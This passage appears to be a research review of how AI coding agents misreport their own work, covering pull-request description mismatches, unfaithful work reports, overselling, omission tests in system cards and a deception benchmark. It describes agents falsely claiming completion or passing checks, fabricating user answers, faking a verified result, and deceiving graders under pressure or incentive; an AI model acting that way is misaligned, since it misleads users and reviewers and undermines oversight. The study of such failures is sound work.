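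A placeholder description such as "I'm starting to work on it" is useless, but nobody would approve a change because of it. A false claim such as "Adds tests" is much more likely to mislead a reviewer.

### What happened to the flagged requests

Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the rest. Merged requests took a mean of 55.8 hours to merge if they were flagged and 16.0 hours if they weren't. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust, but say their data can't establish cause and effect. It would be good news if reviewers do notice bad descriptions and reject the requests, because the second link of the weak-link hypothesis would then often fail.

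But a more mundane explanation is that many of the flagged requests were empty or abandoned drafts. Copilot immediately opens a pull request with an empty commit and adds the real changes later, according to VS Code's *GitHub Copilot coding agent*. Until October 2025, the first title was the user's prompt, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025) explains that the agent adds its summary of the changes to the body only when it finishes.

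If a user asks Copilot to "Add tests for the login page" and the session fails after a minute, the user may close the pull request with that title still in place and no code in it. An annotator would reasonably mark this as a phantom change, but the title was an instruction to the agent, and a reviewer could easily see that the code was missing. Gong and colleagues seem to have seen many such cases, since they advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers like "[WIP]" (work in progress) and "[Failed]". They don't report how many of the 406 had an empty diff.

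The merge rates by agent fit this explanation well for Copilot.

| Agent | Flagged requests merged | Other requests merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | 8 of 234 (3.4%) | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 21 of 31 (67.7%) | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 1 of 2 (50.0%) | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 80 of 128 (62.5%) | 87.2% |
| Devin | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 58.3% |

Excluding Copilot's pull requests, projects merged 62% of the flagged requests and about 82% of the others. This narrows the gap from 52 percentage points to about 20, and most of the remaining gap comes from Codex. For Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

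Gong and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of changed code, and the link between mismatch and rejection remained. This suggests that Copilot doesn't account for the whole gap, but it doesn't fully rule out an effect from empty drafts. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects are somewhat more likely to merge small changes, so a regression might predict that a pull request with no code is likely to be merged. When the project closes it instead, the regression could attribute the rejection to the description.

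The flagged pull requests had a mean of 0.42 reviews and 0.37 comments, compared with 0.74 and 0.64 for the others. One might expect more discussion of the flagged requests if reviewers were objecting to the descriptions, but the differences are slight, and a reviewer can also close a bad request without commenting.

Studies of why projects reject agents' work lend some support to both explanations. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests and found that 228 (38%) had no meaningful human interaction before they closed. They attributed only 7 (1%) to a wrong task description. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers 306 rejected bug fixes from four agents, excluding Codex. In 23 cases the agent had failed, sometimes without committing anything, and another 53 requests had closed after inactivity.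 But one reviewer noticed the kind of mismatch that Gong and colleagues have in mind, complaining that "this PR is not doing what it says".

Reviewers often reject pull requests without giving a clear reason. Abujadallah and colleagues found none for 49.3% of the rejections they studied. The share was 33.1% in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) and 67.9% in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), whose sample also included human-written requests. A rejection therefore rarely shows whether anyone compared the description with the code.

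Unfinished drafts probably explain most of Copilot's gap, and therefore more than half of the overall gap. Part of the remaining 20 points may be due to reviewers noticing bad descriptions. But an agent that writes a bad description may well have also written bad code, which reviewers could have rejected without reading the description closely.

The merge times are even harder to interpret. The breakdowns by agent and by task cover only 112 of the 115 flagged requests that were merged, and these took about 34 hours on average. For the overall mean to be 55.8 hours, the other three must have averaged around five weeks. Unflagged requests in the same breakdowns averaged about 13 hours, so there is still a difference, but when Gong and colleagues compared the agents one by one, it was statistically significant only for Codex. Copilot's flagged requests merged faster than its unflagged ones.

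Gong and colleagues describe the extra 40 hours as wasted, but this is how long the request stayed open, which could include nights and weekends when nobody was looking at it. A quick merge also doesn't mean that someone read the code adequately. Watanabe and colleagues found that half of Codex's requests closed or merged within 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute. That isn't long enough to review much code, though some users may have read it before opening the request.

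The 115 flagged requests that projects merged are more relevant to the weak-link hypothesis than the 291 they didn't. Some of the 115 will be false alarms, which were presumably easier to merge than requests with real mismatches. Gong and colleagues didn't check whether the merged code caused problems. The mismatches that the score missed may matter even more, because projects merged 80% of unflagged requests. These missed mismatches probably include most of the omissions.

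### Agents compared with human authors

Gong and colleagues' study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents misdescribe changes more often than programmers do. Two other studies based on AIDev compare agents with humans, but they measure similarity rather than whether the descriptions are accurate.

Both use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

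cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by humans. Mean similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for humans when measured with the model CodeBERT, and 0.825 and 0.782 with a related model, GraphCodeBERT. They conclude that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits, and match them at least as well as humans' descriptions match theirs.

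It's hard to say whether a similarity of 0.936 is good, because CodeBERT gives high scores to almost any pair of texts. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) explains that the vectors of such models crowd into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts look alike. In *Isotropy Matters*, Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024) tested whether CodeBERT could match comments to the code they belonged to. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right code always ranks first. Without extra training for the task, CodeBERT scored between 0.000 and 0.011 across seven programming languages, which means the right code was usually nowhere near the top. Ogenrwot and Businge don't mention any extra training, and they don't report how high a description scores against an unrelated diff, which would provide a baseline.

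They also removed the plus and minus signs from the diffs before scoring them, so a change that adds a null check and one that deletes the same check become identical texts. The description "Add null check" gets the same score for both, although it is true only of the first.

Studying only merged requests also makes agents look better. Projects turned down 72% of the requests that Gong and colleagues flagged, so such a study leaves out most of the worst descriptions. Merged requests are still arguably the right group to study for the weak-link hypothesis.

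*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* reports a more mixed result from samples of 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by humans. Agents had a higher median similarity than humans on single commits (0.72 against 0.68) but a slightly lower one on whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). The researchers conclude that agents describe individual commits precisely but struggle to combine several commits into one description.

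The measurements don't really test this, though it is plausible and fits the worry that an agent may assemble a description from its own commit messages without rereading the diff. For single commits, the score is the similarity between the actual commit message and one that CodeT5, a small model, generated from the diff. A correct message could lose points if CodeT5 described the change incorrectly. For whole pull requests, the score compares the description only with the commit messages, not with the diff. An agent could therefore score well by writing "add tests" in both places without adding any, or lose points for rereading the diff and mentioning something its commit messages had left out.

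The differences between agents and humans are also small, particularly for whole pull requests. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the commit messages and scored both groups low, with a median of 4 out of 10 for agents and 2 for humans. The researchers warn that these scores may not fully capture factual correctness.

### Why similarity is a poor test of truth

Gong and colleagues tested how well an embedding model's measure of similarity picks out false descriptions, using their own 600 hand-labelled pull requests. The model did badly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.150, against 0.630 for their formula. Its precision was 0.083, compared with 0.07 for picking descriptions at random. Its recall was 0.786, so it must have flagged about 398 of the 600 descriptions to find 33 of the 42 clear mismatches.

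Similarity depends heavily on which words two texts share, and a single word can make a statement false. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding the harmless words "very well" to a long sentence about grant funding gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences gave a higher similarity, 0.98, even though the sentences then contradicted each other.

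Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check in a working system that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check raised an alarm when similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 instructions with altered meanings, and it caught none. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96. The check did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and on changed quantities. A pull request description would contain this sort of error if it said the session timeout went from 15 minutes to 24 minutes instead of 24 hours.

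Frias's test sets were small, but a better embedding model might help, because the best ones did much better than the one in the audited system when the amount of shared wording was held constant. Comparing a description with a diff is harder than comparing two sentences, though, because the description is in English and the diff is in code. A single false clause also has less effect on the comparison when the description is long. If nine sentences are right and the tenth falsely says "adds tests", the description as a whole will still closely resemble the change. Models that read both texts and reason about them may do better, and *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark to test this on commit messages.

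*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents' claims to users about the work they did, such as "I ran the full test suite", with the record of their actions.

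## How often do agents misreport their own work in everyday use?

In a work report, an agent makes claims about events as well as code, for example that the tests ran, a fix worked or the change reached the right branch. One study checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against records of what the agents did and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Two other studies of everyday use give headline figures of 23% and 2%, but they count different things.

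### Checking reports against the record

The 37% figure comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, by Wenhao Yang and colleagues (2026). They used a public collection of session logs from *SWE-chat*, by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026). Developers contribute logs by installing a tool that records their sessions with an agent and links the record to their commits.

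Yang and colleagues picked 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. They excluded texts that weren't work reports and a few unclear cases, which left 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool outputs, and another checked the result.

They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the record could support. A missing test was not enough by itself to make a claim unfaithful, and they left a claim unresolved when the evidence was missing. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained an unfaithful claim, 100 of them more than one. The true share among these reports could be higher, because the count leaves out unresolved claims. Chance variation in a sample of this size is about 4.5 percentage points either way.

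Most individual claims were faithful. The published scores of a detector built for the study imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims with a definite label were unfaithful. Each report made five or six claims with a definite label on average, so an agent had several chances per report to get one wrong.

### What the false claims are about

To sort unfaithful claims by type, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. The researchers also checked these claims against the record, which helps because an agent might apologize for something it got right. They classified 339 claims and left out 56 that they couldn't settle from the record.

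| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes, with number of claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Work less complete than stated (110); behaviour that fails under a promised condition (71); an intermediate result taken as proof that something works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong outcome of a check (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong numbers (11) |
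| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect rule about how a tool or program behaves (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Work credited to the wrong object (13) or the wrong version (12); information credited to the wrong source (3) |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

In one case of overstated success, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and told the user that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread the routine only after that, and found that it split its SQL (the language of database commands) into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so the routine created no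 tables.

A reviewer could easily miss this. A chunk might look like the following, where the table is invented:

```sql
-- Stores the latest checkpoint
CREATE TABLE checkpoints (id INTEGER);
```

A programmer would read this as a command with a note above it, but a routine that tests only the first two characters would treat the whole chunk as a comment.

In the second case, the agent delivered its work to the wrong place. A user wanted it to update a pull request from an outside contributor, whose branch was in a fork (a separate copy of the repository). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. The user noticed because the pull request's page still showed conflicts, which are edits that clash with the main code. The agent then tried pushing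 to the branch name it expected, which also had no effect. Eventually it worked out that it had the wrong repository, pushed the merge to the fork and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the right commit.

Much of the work in these two cases was real. The agent in the first did add the calls, and the tests in the second did pass. A reader who spot-checked either report would find a genuine edit or a genuine test run, and might well stop there. The same pattern recurs in several of the other cases:

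- A rebuilt plugin passed a 19-millisecond startup test against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, and it hung on the next attempt.
- An agent ran a tool that looks for code errors, cut the output down to a line saying how many files the tool had checked, and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.
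- An agent pushed a real fix and said it was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

These cases also explain most of the gap between 37% and the 1.7% of pull request descriptions that Gong and colleagues flagged. Their formula would easily pass a description of the database fix, because the agent edited database code and said so. The agent's claim about what the edit achieved was false, but checking it requires reading the routine carefully or restarting the server.

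The true share of false claims that overstate success may be lower than 69.3%, because the figure covers only false claims that users noticed. People find out quickly when a "finished" feature doesn't work, but they may never check the number of items in a list or question a plausible explanation of a bug.

### What happens after a user objects

Dealing with a challenged claim took a mean of 4.3 further user turns (median 3). The agent's recorded response and execution time averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6) and exceeded 32 minutes in the slowest tenth of cases. These times exclude gaps when the user was reading, thinking or doing something else.

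Misreports account for only part of this follow-up. In the "Done" case, an accurate report would have prevented the confusion, but the agent would still have had to complete the merge. Yang and colleagues count that repair as part of the follow-up, which makes sense for describing users' experience but doesn't isolate the effect of the misreport.

Users were also unhappier in these cases. A language model labelled 40% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in other sessions. Without each user's first objection, the figure was still 31%. Some of this dissatisfaction is surely annoyance that the software didn't work, and the study can't separate that from annoyance at the agent's false report.

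### How often developers complain about it

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for any breakdown between developer and agent in 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories. The researchers counted an episode only if the developer corrected the agent or complained in the conversation. GPT-5.4 extracted candidate episodes and then, in a second pass, discarded almost half as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

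Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. This was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). In over a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an instruction, for instance when it claimed to have met a requirement that it hadn't.

In one example, a developer asked an agent to go through a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all 10 items were in place and that the whole chain of functions was complete. When the developer tried the feature, they immediately got a database error about a missing column.

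Complaints became rarer over time, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. From February 2025 to April 2026, the fitted rate of episodes fell by about 0.12 per user turn, a large drop given averages of 0.132 in code-editor sessions and 0.051 in command-line sessions. Misreports could still have become rarer, because the total fell so much. In a hypothetical case where episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 turns and the misreporting share rose from 20% to 25%, misreports would fall from 2 to 1.25 per 100 turns.

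The rise in misreporting's share is statistically significant for all sessions together, but not for editor sessions or command-line sessions separately. Misreporting has a larger share in command-line sessions than in editor sessions (26.66% compared with 20.36%), and command-line sessions became more common late in the period, so the change in mix could account for part of the rise. It could also account for part of the fall in complaints, since command-line sessions have fewer episodes per turn.

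### How many cases are serious

Misreports range from a wrong count of to-do items to a false claim that a security fix is live, so it would help to know how many are serious. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by Transluce, a research lab that studies the behaviour of AI systems, tries to find out. Transluce had Claude Opus 5 judge whole sessions for what it calls overselling. An agent oversells if its messages, including commit messages and pull request texts, would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. An accurate statement must also have been easily available to the agent, so an honest mistake it couldn't have spotted doesn't count.

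Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, and severe overselling in 1.8%, or roughly 86 sessions. A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. To avoid false alarms, Transluce told the judge to resolve any doubt about severity in the agent's favour and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a product as part of a planning procedure. The question tool was broken and returned empty answers to all sixteen questions. The agent made up an answer each time, wrote the results into a file as the user's decisions and committed it. The user was confused about "where the answers actually came from". In a milder case, an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. It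 had written the link and the new version had gone live, so the link was probably there. Transluce counts this as overselling but calls it a close decision.

Transluce's severity bar is awkward for judging the risk to code review. Under its rules, consequences are serious if, for example, the false claim covers code that has already been deployed or merged into the main branch without real review. A loose "tests pass" on a pull request still awaiting review would normally fall below the bar, unless the agent had plainly invented the result. This is reasonable for measuring harm already done, but the weak-link hypothesis is about how closely a reviewer decides to look at the code after reading "tests pass".

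### Putting the figures together

| Study | Figure | What it is a share of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% with an unfaithful claim | 435 work reports, one per session |
| Transluce | 34.7% with any overselling | 4,788 sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% involving a misreport | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected |
| Transluce | 1.8% with severe overselling | The same 4,788 sessions |

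The two highest figures are close partly by coincidence. A session can contain many reports, so a larger share of sessions than of single reports should contain a false claim. But Yang and colleagues count small numerical errors and wrong technical explanations, some of which wouldn't meet Transluce's test of misleading a reasonable user about the state of the work. Both studies also draw on SWE-chat, so their agreement doesn't show that the rate holds elsewhere.

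To compare the 22.58% with the other figures, we need to convert it to a share of sessions. It represents about 3,640 episodes, which would cover at most 18% of the 20,574 sessions, even if no session had more than one. That is about half of Transluce's 34.7%. Some of the difference comes from the definitions and the mix of sessions, but some is presumably due to misreports that nobody challenged. Tang and colleagues can't detect a misreport if the developer fixes the code without comment, or believes the report and moves on. The second case matters most for the weak-link hypothesis.

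Omissions are probably undercounted as well. Transluce found it harder to catch an agent leaving something out, such as a required review that never took place, because the judge has to search the entire session for something that isn't there. Yang and colleagues annotated the claims in each report, so a report that omitted the session timeout could pass as faithful if its claims were all true.

The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and abandoned sessions may leave no record. These users are also unusually vocal, pushing back in about half of all turns, according to Baumann and colleagues. The kind of work matters too. Transluce ran the same judge on 3,627 of its own sessions and found overselling in only 5.7%, with 0.1% severe. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the first-hand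 account that inspired the measurement, describes frequent overselling but says that long, unsupervised runs on difficult tasks make it more common and more visible.

The results are also getting old. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling, and several newer models have replaced it. Opus 4.7 oversold in 8 of 46 sessions, half the rate of Opus 4.6, but Transluce warns against such comparisons because people used the models for different tasks. OpenAI predicted from simulated ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Those flags cover all kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI rates most overclaiming as low severity, so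 it isn't clear how much ordinary misreporting has declined.

The rate that matters to a reviewer is the share of reports with a false claim or omission that changes the review. None of these studies measures it, but it is presumably well below 37% and could be well above 1.8%.

### Does training reward overstated success?

When agents misreport their work, they mostly overstate their success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents, and compares their final reports with the record. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Some overstatement is unavoidable, because an agent that overlooks a fault will report success, but it would be useful to know whether training makes it worse.

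Tang and colleagues suggest that training might contribute to misreporting. Developers of coding agents use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Test results are easy to score, but the accuracy of a report is much harder to measure. If the score depends only on the tests, a false report doesn't lower it. If a language model also grades the work and favors confident wording, a false report can raise the score.

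Suppose two agents each finish 70% of their tasks, but one reports honestly and the other always writes "Done". If a grader reads only the reports and gives 1 point for reported success and 0 for admitted failure, the honest agent averages 0.7 and the other averages 1. If the grader also checks the record and gives 0 for a false "Done", both agents average 0.7, so honesty still brings no advantage. Training would favour honest reports only if the grader scored a false "Done" below an admitted failure.

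Some evidence suggests that confident claims of success can fool graders. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Laksh Advani as finding that language models acting as judges can rely on confident closing language. They also describe two cases from training. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. In the SALMON project, an assistant began adding remarks that its answers were helpful or perfect, and the researchers had to add a rule against the assistant judging its own performance.

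But Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which persuasive replies that ignored the task won less than 1% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge, although more elaborate attacks worked. Neither training case involved a coding agent's report to a user.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) give the most direct evidence that training can shift a model towards what its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more, but the experiment didn't measure false reports about the model's own work in ordinary coding.

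The trend in complaints also fits the explanation, since wrong code made up a smaller share of them over time and misreporting a larger share. But when one share falls, another has to rise, and the mix of sessions also changed, which makes the comparison less reliable. Tang and colleagues' labels list the cause as unclear from the log in nearly half of the misreporting episodes.

There may also be more than one cause. In the database case, nothing suggests that the agent knew its routine was discarding the commands. It seems to have inferred that the fix worked and never checked. OpenAI describes a different case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. The script had set the answer to the known target, and according to OpenAI's monitor, the model knew that it had done neither. A reward for apparent success could encourage both kinds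 of failure, but better checking would prevent only the first. Models also learn from text by human programmers, who presumably rarely write down what they failed to test.

To help settle the matter, Yang and colleagues propose training agents on the same tasks with and without feedback on the individual claims in their reports, then comparing how accurately they report. They foresee two problems. An agent could avoid penalties by being vague, and if the feedback comes from an imperfect detector, the agent might learn to evade it. To illustrate the first problem, they describe an agent that said it had updated seven places in an interface but had missed one, a chart button. A useful correction would keep the claim about the other six and flag the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would lose an accurate account of the six updates.

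Logs of ordinary work are poor evidence of an agent's motives, partly because nobody decided in advance what an honest report should contain. In a controlled test, researchers can define this beforehand. For example, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ask agents to review a set of files and then check whether the agents opened every file.

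## Do agents disclose failures and sabotage when they are tested?

Test results vary widely on whether agents disclose failures and sabotage. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems in only 3.7% of the flawed coding sessions it summarized, while the newer Claude Opus 5 behaved deceptively in 64% of coding tasks that gave it a motive or an opportunity to deceive. In a sabotage test, most of the models that interfered with their users' work told the users, but one hid it more than half the time.

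### Mistakes and deception

A false report shows only that an agent was wrong, unless there is evidence that the agent had the correct information. For example, an agent might mistakenly report "All tests pass" when one test is failing because it ran the tests in one folder and took them for the whole set, or because it cut the output short and never saw the failure. But if it wrote "All tests pass" after seeing output that included "1 failed", deception becomes a serious possibility.

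Even when a failure appears in the session's output, the agent may have overlooked it. A long session can produce thousands of lines, and a model can miss one, as a person can. The case for deception is stronger if the model mentions the failure in its written reasoning and then denies it in its report, although written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 argues that when an early model left out something important, it had probably failed to notice it, but that a recent, more capable model is more likely to have noticed and still said nothing, perhaps because it was concentrating on the task or the information was inconvenient. (A system card is the report on safety and ability that a developer publishes with a new model.) This judgment about likelihood can't settle a particular case. In the card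 for its next large model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic accepts that there is no sharp line between ignoring a mistake and missing it.

Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal activity as well. Anthropic has a tool that translates this activity into short English descriptions. In one conversation, Mythos 5 described an image in detail although the conversation contained only a placeholder for it. The tool's descriptions repeatedly characterized the model as fabricating. That looks more like deception than confusion, but Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions can also be made up.

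Deceptive omissions are also hard to distinguish from mistakes. In the session-timeout example, the agent changed `15` to `1440` itself, so it had the information, but it could have left the change out of the description because it wrongly considered it minor. Before calling the omission deceptive, one would want some sign that the agent had considered mentioning the change and decided against it.

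### Summarizing a coding session that went wrong

Anthropic's code-summary honesty test puts the failure directly in front of the model:

1. The researchers take the record of a coding session in which something went wrong. Tests may be failing, a requested feature may be missing, or the agent may have made a design decision that nobody approved.
2. They load the record into the model's context as if the model had done the work itself.
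3. They add a message from the user asking for a summary, either as a status report or as a PR description. Some versions are neutral and others begin with praise, such as "Looks like you did a great job!"
4. They check whether the summary raises the problem.

The user never asks whether anything went wrong, so a model can fail the test without writing anything false. This makes it one of the few tests that measure omissions properly. The unapproved design decisions are similar to the timeout case.

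Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 failed to raise the important events 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and generally more capable model. The card calls this a five-fold drop, but the figures differ by a factor of about seven and a half. It reports only one rate per model, so it isn't clear whether praise made the summaries worse or whether PR descriptions left out more than status reports did.

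Anthropic reran the test on Mythos 5 and found it slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other Claude models in the comparison. The text of the card gives no exact rate. Digital Applied's blog post *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites the card for rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, the version of the same model with more safeguards, and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both figures fit Anthropic's description, which puts earlier models above 50%, although they can't all be above 50% if Mythos Preview's 27.6% still holds.

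These rates cover only sessions that contained a failure. If, for illustration, 30% of an agent's sessions contained a failure that the user would probably miss, about 1% of all Opus 4.8's summaries would leave out such a failure (0.30 × 0.037), compared with about 20% of Sonnet 4.6's. This is a large improvement if the test is at all like real work.

### What another model's transcript can show

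The model under test summarizes work that it didn't do. Anthropic calls such transcripts "off-policy", meaning the model might not have produced them itself. Tests with these transcripts can still show whether a model reports a visible failure when someone asks an open question about the work, and a reviewer needs at least that from a PR description.

Tests that use another model's transcripts can't show as much about how a model describes its own errors. An agent that misread the task at the start will probably write its summary from the same misreading. An agent that took a shortcut may have concluded a hundred steps earlier that the shortcut was fine. Faults may be easier to see in another model's transcript, as in a colleague's work. The transcripts are also shorter than the real sessions in which Anthropic has seen this behaviour. For both reasons, the 3.7% figure could well be too low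 for an agent that reports on its own long session.

However, Anthropic took the transcripts from earlier training runs and picked cases in which the original model had misled the user in its closing summary. These cases should therefore be more likely than an average failed session to lead a model to write a misleading summary.

This choice may also exaggerate the improvement over time. If Sonnet 4.6 or a similar model produced some of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.6 was tested on situations where such a model had already misled someone, while newer models were tested on situations that weren't chosen for their own failures. Anthropic notes the same effect in a different test, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did badly because Anthropic had built the test from cases where that model made up a tool's output. Anthropic doesn't say which models wrote the coding transcripts, so the size of any such effect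 is unknown, but it would have to be very large to account for a fall from 65% to 5%.

Anthropic describes this and several related tests as relatively simple "toy" evaluations, but believes the ranking of models on the code-summary test predicts how they compare in real use. This reading seems sensible, because the ranking is more believable than the exact rates.

### Later Claude models

The code-summary test doesn't appear in the contents of the system cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic has published other measures for some of these models, but none directly replaces the test.

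Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes about 3,200 simulated investigations, in which one model probes the behaviour of the model under test and another scores it. Opus 5 scored considerably better than its predecessors on "important omissions" and on failing to disclose bad or lazy behaviour. The scores depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models, and they don't measure how often a summary leaves something out.

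According to the same card, Opus 5 sometimes added fixes, tests and new files during training that the user hadn't asked for. In every case that Anthropic examined in full, the model disclosed what it had added, "though sometimes only partially". Partial disclosure could be risky because a reviewer who sees two unrequested edits listed has less reason to suspect a third.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 avoids the problem of borrowed transcripts by counting episodes from the models' own training in which the final report contradicts what the model did. On tasks shared by several generations of models, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%.

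These rates are far lower than the 37% of reports with an unfaithful claim that Yang and colleagues found in real sessions, probably mainly because the methods differ. Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions and was built to avoid false alarms, even if that means missing some cases. It would miss most omissions and most claims that merely go beyond the evidence. Training tasks also differ from a developer's daily work. The decline since Opus 4.6 is encouraging, but 0.18% is not an estimate of how often a reviewer will receive a misleading summary.

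Models can also disclose the same fact more or less plainly. In another of Anthropic's tests, a small program calculates users' average age and counts a missing age as zero. In one data set, 2 of the 42 users had no recorded age, which lowered the average from 37.0 to 35.24. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation, told the user why, and explained how to undo the correction. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, told the user that they lowered the average, and offered to change the code, but it called the existing treatment a "convention". Anthropic counts both models as having raised the issue. A busy reader would be more likely to act on the first message, because "convention" suggests that somebody chose to count missing ages as zero.

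### Adding a motive or an opportunity

Apart from occasional praise, the code-summary test gives the model little reason to mislead anyone. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in situations that do give them a reason. It defines deception as goal-directed behaviour in which an agent misrepresents the situation through false or misleading statements or actions. To separate deception from honest error, the tests give the agent the relevant facts. For example, if a tool has reported that a file doesn't exist, the agent can't innocently say that it downloaded the file.

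The benchmark contains 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions in a pair have the same facts, materials, tools and limits. The neutral version sets out routine requirements, and the induced version adds one of four conditions:

- pressure, such as a warning that the agent may be replaced if it misses a deadline
- an incentive, such as a reward or a place in a ranking
- an opportunity, such as a system that trusts the agent's own account of its checks
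- a conflict, such as a demand to preserve an earlier conclusion despite evidence against it

The opportunity condition resembles the position of an agent whose reviewer reads only the summary.

For the coding tasks, Xu and colleagues took functions from 16 real Python projects and asked agents to complete, modify or test code. The agents could see some of the tests, while other checks remained hidden. A separate group of tasks covers the use of tools and reports on the results. In both groups Claude Fable 5 acts as the judge. It receives the task information and the agent's trajectory and labels the behaviour deceptive or not. The benchmark then compares the share of deceptive cases in the two versions:

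Δp = p(induced) − p(neutral)

For GPT-5.6 Sol on coding, this is 31.7% − 1.6%, an increase of 30.1 percentage points.

| Model | Coding, neutral | Coding, induced | Tool reports, neutral | Tool reports, induced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 68.1% | 11.1% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4% | 64.4% | 9.3% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.2% | 43.5% | 19.1% | 78.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.9% | 40.1% | 6.0% | 54.8% |
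| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.6% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 36.8% |
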